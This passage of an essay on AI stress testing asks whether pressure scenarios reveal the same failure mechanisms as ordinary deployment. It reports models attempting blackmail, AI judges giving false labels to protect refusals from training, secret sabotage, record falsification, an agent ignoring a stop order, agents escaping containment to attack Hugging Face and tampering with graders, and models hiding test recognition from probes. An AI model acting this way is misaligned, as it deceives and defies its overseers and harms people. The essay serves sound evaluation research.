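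The exchange weakens the case that most of the resistance came from a wish to survive. The failures are still relevant, though. Real instructions often conflict, so confusion about priorities is a mechanism that can easily operate in ordinary use.

Confusion is a less convincing explanation of the blackmail. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. An instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced espionage from 96 to 75 per cent. Ambiguity may have contributed to the original rates, but it can't explain why so many failures remained after a direct ban.

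Lynch and colleagues separate the two causes more cleanly in an experiment on AI judges. They gave each judge a transcript in which a model had refused an instruction, usually on ethical grounds that Claude models tend to share, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". One version of the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse. Another version said the opposite.

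| Judge | Wrong labels if the correct label would discourage refusal | Wrong labels if the correct label would not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts and the question were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the stated consequence rather than a general inability to understand the question. Loose wording also caused some errors. Without any stated consequence, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8 per cent of the time, and it usually reasoned that an ethical refusal was compliance with some higher rule.

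Lynch and colleagues then defined "non-compliant" strictly. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, but in 75.6 per cent of calls it now gave no valid label, mostly because it refused to choose. The model probably still objected to the consequence, and the clearer definition changed the failure mode from a false answer to a refusal. This is an improvement because a developer can see a refusal. With the same definition, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2 per cent of calls.

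### When the model suspects a test

Extreme pressure can also change the failure mechanism by making the test recognisable. *Stated values, revealed habits* suggests distinguishing tests of ability from tests of propensity by asking whether knowing about the evaluation would improve the model's score. A model that recognises a test of honesty may pass for that reason alone, whereas it would still have to solve the problems in a maths test.

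*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which cues from a test can affect a model's behaviour. The model may respond to a regular feature of test prompts only because training happened to link that feature with a certain kind of answer, or it may behave well under observation in order to pursue something else later. The two can look identical during the evaluation, and either would violate the same-mechanism condition if the cue is absent in ordinary use.

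Anthropic added an instruction to its blackmail scenario asking Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model classified the scenario as an evaluation 64.8 per cent of the time and as real 21.4 per cent of the time, and gave no definite answer in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 6.5 per cent of the runs it classified as an evaluation and in 55.1 per cent of those it classified as real.

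Anthropic infers that its tests may underestimate misbehaviour in real situations, but cautions that a model's stated belief may not be its actual one. The notice itself also seems to have lowered the blackmail rate. Even if the model had attempted blackmail in every run where it stated no belief either way, the overall rate would have been only 30 per cent, compared with 86 or 96 per cent in the versions without the notice. Being asked to consider its situation may have made the model more careful, whatever it concluded.

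Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage did not follow the same pattern. It secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These numbers are too small to show a difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test more often than any other model and was the only one that repeatedly sabotaged in secret. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that it did both because it recognised the scenario as a test.

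A hypothetical example shows how a model's ability to recognise tests can reverse a result. Suppose mild pressure makes the model misbehave in 20 per cent of the runs it treats as real, and strong pressure in 40 per cent. It recognises 10 per cent of the mild scenarios as tests and 70 per cent of the strong ones.

| Misbehaviour once the model recognises the test | Overall rate, mild pressure | Overall rate, strong pressure |
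|---|---|---|
| 2%, because it behaves well under observation | 18% | 13% |
| 60%, because it plays along with the story | 24% | 54% |

In the first row, the measured rate falls even though the pressure doubles misbehaviour in the runs the model took to be real. In the second row, the measured rate more than doubles, but most of the failures under strong pressure are play-acting.

### Disposition or artefact

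On one reading, these tests reveal a *disposition*, a stable tendency that a rare real situation would also trigger. The same prompts led models from several companies to attempt blackmail, and the control runs show that particular pressures caused the behaviour. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under each of eight assigned goals, including four pairs of opposites, so the result does not depend on one strange instruction. It also attempted blackmail more often when its output described the situation as real.

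Even rare situations can produce many failures when a system is widely used. Suppose agents run a billion sessions a year and one in ten million, or 100 sessions, presents a comparable threat and opportunity. If the agents attempt blackmail in 55 per cent of those, there will be 55 attempts a year. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Lynch and colleagues have since cited a case with a somewhat similar failure mode, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

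On the other reading, the behaviour is an *artefact* of the tests. The experimenters gave the model a secret, a threat and a deadline and removed every decent alternative, so it may just be continuing the story in the most predictable way. Its behaviour also changes with details that should hardly matter if it had a settled goal. Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail with the original prompt, but did so in 12 per cent of runs after a small addition. Leak rates ranged from 2 to 84 per cent across the eight goals. The full combination of circumstances may also never occur in ordinary use.

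Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a related criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of unwanted goals) with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were testing. They think AI researchers risk making the same mistakes.

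This criticism is strongest against single transcripts and the models' dramatic explanations of their own behaviour. It is weaker against experiments that change one factor and count the results, such as Anthropic's control runs and especially the judging experiment. Defenders of extreme scenarios also argue that a model should not resort to blackmail even in a contrived situation. That is a reasonable standard for a model's conduct, but it doesn't explain how a similar situation would arise in practice and lead to harm, as the critics ask.

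The two readings can both be true. A model that plays a part because the scene resembles fiction would still do damage if a real situation resembled fiction closely enough, though such situations are probably rarer than ordinary conflicts over goals. The evidence on the AI judges favours a disposition, at least in the kinds of case that Lynch and colleagues chose. Conflicting instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown. The blackmail experiments show which pressures trigger blackmail but not why, so we can't tell from them how widely it would occur.

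### Reading the results as a search for weaknesses

Many of these difficulties matter less if developers treat the tests like a HALT and ask only what broke and whether to fix it. A single run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped an experiment's data is enough to show that the pipeline accepted an unapproved file. The developer can add a check that the file matches the approved version without knowing why the model made the swap or how often it would do so in a real laboratory. Some other weaknesses have similarly simple fixes. Developers can remove a dangerous tool that the agent doesn't need, say plainly that a shutdown takes priority, and let an AI judge decline to answer.

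As with hardware, developers have to repeat the test after the fix. When Lynch and colleagues gave the judges an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong labels fell from 82.2 to 26.7 per cent. Most of the other answers were refusals, which a developer can handle, but the fix did not eliminate the wrong labels.

Expensive fixes such as retraining require better knowledge of the cause, because they can make another failure more likely. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy records that reveal a suspicious payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it sent warnings to investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Training it to follow its user more closely might prevent the unauthorised warnings but make it more willing to falsify the records, while training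 it to act on its own judgement might do the reverse.

When a newer AI model passes the test, the result is also harder to interpret than in hardware, because the model may have learned from public accounts of the scenario that exposed the old one. To check whether retraining has removed the weakness, and not just the response to a familiar scenario, a developer needs to test the same conflict in a setting that is new to the model.

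## How the same-mechanism condition could be checked for AI

No single check can show that an AI stress test and ordinary use share a failure mechanism, just as a straight Arrhenius plot could not show it for an adhesive. Seven checks can each expose a different kind of mismatch, and researchers have tried most of them in some form. Testers should write down before running the checks which results would count against a shared mechanism, because afterwards they can find an explanation for almost any pattern of failures.

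### Testing at several levels of pressure

The tester writes versions of one scenario that differ only in pressure, from level 0 (ordinary use) to level 4 (severe), and gives each level its own group of fresh runs. The tester then plots the failure rate against the pressure level and looks for a bend in the curve. PropensityBench can't supply data from separate groups, because each agent received all the pressure messages in turn.

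A failure rate *p* can't go below zero or above 100 per cent, so statisticians usually plot its log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, which has no such limits. Suppose an agent disables a control without permission in 1 per cent of runs at level 2, 5 per cent at level 3 and 21.5 per cent at level 4. The log-odds are −4.60, −2.94 and −1.30, which rise by 1.65 per level and lie on a straight line. Extending the line down to level 0 gives −7.90, so the forecast for ordinary use is

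$$p_0 = \frac{1}{1+e^{7.90}} \approx 0.00037$$

or 0.037 per cent, about one run in 2,700.

Now suppose the agent also disables the control in 0.2 per cent of runs for a different reason, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction, and that pressure does not change this rate.

| Pressure level | Failure rate, first mechanism alone | Failure rate, both mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.5% | 21.7% |
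| 3 | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.39% |
| 0 | 0.037% | 0.24% |

The second mechanism adds little to the failure rate at high pressure, but it makes the true rate in ordinary use about six times the forecast. Refitting the line to the slightly higher rates at levels 2 to 4 raises the forecast only to about 0.05 per cent. Those rates depart so little from a straight line that a tester would need more than 100,000 runs at each of the three levels to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bend. Adding level 1 helps much more, because the second mechanism doubles the rate there.

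A straight line is also weaker evidence here than it is for temperature. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 only label the levels, so a tester who is free to choose the spacing between them can put any three rising rates on a line. One remedy is to set the spacing with one group of scenarios and check whether the same spacing gives a straight line in another. A bend in the second group would count against the same-mechanism condition. A change in the kind of failure from one level to the next would also count against it, whatever the spacing.

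### Removing features of the scenario one at a time

Testers can also start from a scenario that produces failures and remove elements one at a time, such as the deadline, the threat or the incriminating email. If the failures stop when testers remove something that ordinary use never contains, the mechanism is stress-induced. If the failures depend on something common, such as a locked file that blocks unfinished work, they are more likely to occur in practice. Anthropic used control runs of this kind to trace the blackmail to a threat or a conflict over goals.

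Every version should run on the complete agent with its tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warn that a bare model's answers may not carry over to an agent. A tester who removes the tools along with the threat therefore can't tell which change affected the result.

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. If a deadline and a threat are each enough to cause the failure, removing only one changes nothing, and the tester may conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of features avoids this, but with five features it takes 32 versions of the scenario instead of six.

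When a tester checks many features, some will also seem to matter by chance. If none of 20 features has an effect and the tester checks each at the usual 5 per cent significance level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look important. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) deal with a similar problem by splitting the tasks in two. They use the first half to choose the best method of organising an agent's work and to find the kinds of task where that method's advantage shrinks. They then test both choices, unchanged, on the second half.

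In a study by Xu and colleagues with 80 tasks, an agent that planned its work and checked the result did 3.75 percentage points better than a simpler one on the first 40 tasks, but no better on the other 40. The description of the difficult tasks was also unstable, scoring at most 0.37 when the procedure required 0.60. Xu and colleagues caution that 40 tasks are too few to show that the two agents are equally good. Still, the result shows that a search through one set of tasks can turn up a pattern that doesn't recur in another. A tester who searches for the most damaging kind of pressure could find a similarly unreliable pattern.

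### Comparing the reasons that models give

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Readers who don't know the pressure level can sort the failures by the reason given, and the tester can compare the proportions across levels. In the numerical example, the misread instruction accounts for about 1 per cent of failures at level 4 and 84 per cent at level 0. A tester who read even a dozen failures from ordinary runs would probably notice the difference, even though the plot of failure rates looked straight.

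Written reasoning can be used to check the mechanism only if it reflects what drives the behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites two groups that tested this by editing the reasoning. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about being tested, which changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits in openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Written reasoning therefore seems to influence behaviour in some models and tasks but to have little or no effect in others.

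Models also don't always mention that they think they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues report UK AI Security Institute figures showing that, when asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A tester who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

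A clear change in the model's stated reasons between pressure levels is therefore good evidence against the condition. Finding the same reasons at every level is weaker evidence for it, because the reason that matters may be missing from those the model states.

### Reading and shifting a model's recognition of a test

Researchers can look for unstated recognition in a model's *activations*, the numbers that its network computes as it processes text. They feed it pairs of prompts, one of which says that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction *v*, called a *probe*. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes how to score a new prompt. If $h_i$ is the activation at the *i*th of *n* word fragments, the score is

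$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \cdot v$$

A score that rises with pressure would suggest that the stronger scenarios look more like tests to the model. To find out whether this affects behaviour, researchers can use *steering*, which adds the direction to the activations or removes it during a run, and count the failures again. If suppressing test recognition changes the failure rate a lot, the ordinary test result is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

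*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing test awareness left the model's self-preservation rate nearly unchanged, while inducing it cut the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. The first result is reassuring for this model, though there may have been little awareness to suppress, since only 0.8 per cent of the unsteered answers contained words suggesting it. The second result indicates that a model may look safer than it is when it recognises the test. Claude 4.5 Haiku showed signs of awareness in 42.6 per cent of cases and had a self-preservation rate of only 12.7 per cent. The researchers could not steer that model, so they could not tell whether it had little self-preservation bias or was hiding it.

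A test can still predict how a model behaves in real use if the model shows some suspicion that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a task may itself raise this suspicion, and will raise it in ordinary use too if people bring the model the same task. The tester therefore has to compare how often the suspicion arises in the test and in real use, and aim for similar rates rather than zero.

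### Forecasting the ordinary rate and then measuring it

The most direct check is to write down the forecast for level 0 and then run the agent under ordinary conditions. In 5,000 ordinary runs, the expected number of failures is about 2 if the forecast of 0.037 per cent is correct and about 12 if the second mechanism is also present. If the tester decides beforehand to reject the forecast at five or more failures, there is a 4 per cent chance of rejecting a correct forecast and less than a 1 per cent chance of missing the second mechanism. Those 5,000 runs test the forecast better than 300,000 runs at high pressure could. Someone has to read the apparent failures, though, because at rates this low an automated grader's false alarms could outnumber the real failures.

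The ordinary runs must also resemble real use. OpenAI tries to do this by reusing past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. They have the new model write the next reply, then use a grader to measure how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurs. After release, they apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

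Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 records of the model's work and asked whether each record came from an evaluation or from real use. The copies labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. They often relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of alignment tests but only 0.018 per cent of real conversations. For replayed conversations, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

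The same research comes close to testing an acceleration relation. OpenAI also keeps sets of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For each of nine kinds of prohibited content, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their failure rates in real use, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's failure rate in real use. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted that rate more accurately for six of the nine kinds.

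The difficult prompts were even worse at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among problems whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, they predicted the right direction 54 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for replay. This counts against treating failures on such prompts as sped-up versions of ordinary failures. It does not show why the two differ, but developers may improve a model on known problem prompts more than they improve it elsewhere.

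Replay has also produced a badly wrong estimate. OpenAI had found that some models used a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The failure mechanism evidently depended on software details that nobody had considered a form of stress.

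Overall, replay also did not beat the simplest forecast, which assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, it was more accurate for 8, so its main use is to detect change.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls. A third model then tried to pick out the real session from a pair. The third model chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model had none of this extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The data came from coding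 sessions by OpenAI employees, and other kinds of work may be harder to imitate.

Because outsiders can't use OpenAI's private records, Williams and colleagues also replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to catch an error as large as the sixfold one in the example, if the failure is common enough to measure.

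### Comparing test failures with failures in use

Engineers compare cracks that form in a test chamber with cracks that form on a roof. The most detailed comparable evidence for AI agents so far comes from an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to examine the agents' records, and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

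METR looked at the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour. An agent could have several.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 | Closest counterpart in the pressure tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that would score their work | 97 | None in the blackmail or shutdown tests |
| Finding solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 | PropensityBench, where the permitted tool always fails |
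| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | Offers of more power or resources |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 | None |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 | Messages from superiors, in part |
| Helping other agents | 21 | None |

The closest match is with tests in which an agent can't finish its task by permitted means. The evaluation's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, so misunderstanding the rules was not the main problem. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

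Self-preservation, which the blackmail scenario was built around, is a poor match for the agents' behaviour, since some risked failing their own tasks or ending their own runs to get information for the others. Tests that place one agent alone in a fictional office also leave out the influence of other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

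These agents were themselves under test, so the attack was not strictly a field failure, although the company they attacked was real. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation, and about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model it did not intend to release. The agents also thought a grader would read the records of their work, and at least 20 per cent showed an interest in tampering with those records. Knowing they were being evaluated gave them a reason to misbehave, whereas inducing test awareness in the Nemotron model made it behave better.

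How far this carries over to ordinary work depends on what the agents were trying to do, which the stated reasons don't make clear. If they were trying to finish the task, the same mechanism could act wherever a task is blocked. If they were trying to get a passing score, it would matter mainly where software checks or grades an agent's work, which is common in programming but less so elsewhere.

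They are also uncertain as evidence, because METR used AI agents to classify the motives and did not have time to inspect the results carefully. The classifying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause.

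Other published reports have similar limits. Pan and colleagues cite several from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute in which agents escaped the containment of a cybersecurity evaluation or affected real systems, again with some safeguards reduced or disabled. They also cite much less dramatic failures from ordinary use. A consulting firm's report for the Australian government contained references that did not exist, apparently because of AI errors, and an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. As far as the reports show, nobody had threatened these systems or given them a deadline. Tests built around threats would not have been designed to find the mechanisms behind such failures.

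Incident reports can show which mechanisms exist, but not how often they occur. Pan and colleagues use them only to classify causes, because the reports don't include the number of tasks the systems completed without trouble. The 700 attackers also influenced one another, so statistically they are closer to one independent failure than to 700.

### Trying the checks on models with known flaws

Any of these checks could be faulty. Developers can test them by training a model to misbehave for a reason they have chosen, then seeing whether the checks identify that reason. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists use in experiments. For the shutdown case, a developer could train four copies of a model, one for each possible reason, and give them to testers who don't know which is which. If the testers couldn't match each copy to its reason, the developer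 would have little reason to trust their verdict on an ordinary model.

Nobody seems to have run that full experiment, but researchers have run parts of it. Donnelly and colleagues describe a model that Hua and colleagues trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code when it classified its situation as an evaluation. Steering the model towards treating its situation as deployment made the annotations less frequent, as it should have. So steering can change behaviour that depends on recognising a test, at least when researchers have trained that behaviour into the model.

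Detecting whether a model has recognised a test is harder. Donnelly and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign was meant to show when the model had recognised a test without saying so. On a set of harmful requests, the model added the sign 5 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent when it was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated.

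They then tried ten probes on the model's activations, along with a method that translates activations into likely words and another that uses a second model to answer questions about them. None consistently did better than chance at predicting whether the sign would appear. Researchers should therefore be cautious about using a probe to certify that a model has not noticed a test.

The sign is also an imperfect guide. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to one set of exam questions but in only 0.2 per cent of runs of Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, and telling the model that it was being evaluated raised that rate only to 0.4 per cent. Before the extra training, the same model had voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated in 13.5 per cent of those scenarios. The sign is therefore least informative in the kind of test where unstated recognition matters most. The probes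 might also have done better if Donnelly and colleagues had built them on the retrained model instead of the original one.

Xu and colleagues tested their procedure by planting a weakness in simulated results for 200 groups of tasks. The procedure picked out the right kind of task in 92.1 per cent of trials and confirmed the weakness in 70.1 per cent of those, so it succeeded in 64.6 per cent overall. It reported a weakness that wasn't there in less than 2 per cent of trials, so a confirmed weakness is fairly trustworthy. But it missed more than a third of the planted weaknesses, even with five times as many task groups as the real study used for confirmation.

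A check that finds a planted flaw might still miss a natural one. A flaw that developers train in deliberately may have a single cause, while one that arises by accident may have several. Failure to find the planted flaw is more informative, because a check that can't find a simple flaw is unlikely to find a complicated one.

### Circularity, cost and new versions

The direct check runs into the extrapolator's circle again, because it requires measuring the ordinary failure rate, which the pressure test is meant to estimate. For common failures, developers should measure the rate in ordinary runs and skip the pressure test. The test is useful for failures too rare to measure that way, but the direct check isn't available for them.

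Steel's reply to the circle suggests a partial solution, which is to compare an earlier stage of the mechanism that occurs more often than the failure. Suppose that in pressure tests, an agent always searches for the file that sets its permissions before it bypasses a control, and that one search in 20 leads to a bypass. If the forecast for ordinary use is one bypass in a million runs, a tester should expect one search in 50,000 runs, or about three in 150,000. Finding 30 instead would be evidence against the forecast. If there were three, this stage would be about as common as predicted, but the tester would still be assuming that one search in 20 leads to a bypass without pressure.

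Checking the rate of bypasses directly would cost far more. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. At an assumed $1 per run, that would cost $3 million, compared with $5,000 for the 5,000 runs in the earlier example. Replaying old conversations has the same limit. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of including at least one such case is about 10 per cent. Reading the records is also expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to study about 1,300 agent records and the associated messages.

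This evidence also goes out of date quickly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The change of model may not explain all of this, since rates often varied as much within a single release as between releases. A developer who compares two versions should therefore replay the same conversations with both.

Repeating all seven checks for every release would be impractical. Doing the ordinary runs and examining why any of them failed takes comparatively few resources, and would have caught the second mechanism in the example. If the results or the reasons for failure differ from the previous version's, the developer has grounds to repeat the more demanding checks. Even this is difficult with agents that modify themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that such an agent keeps as a new version that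 has to qualify again, so the evidence could become outdated while the agent is still working.
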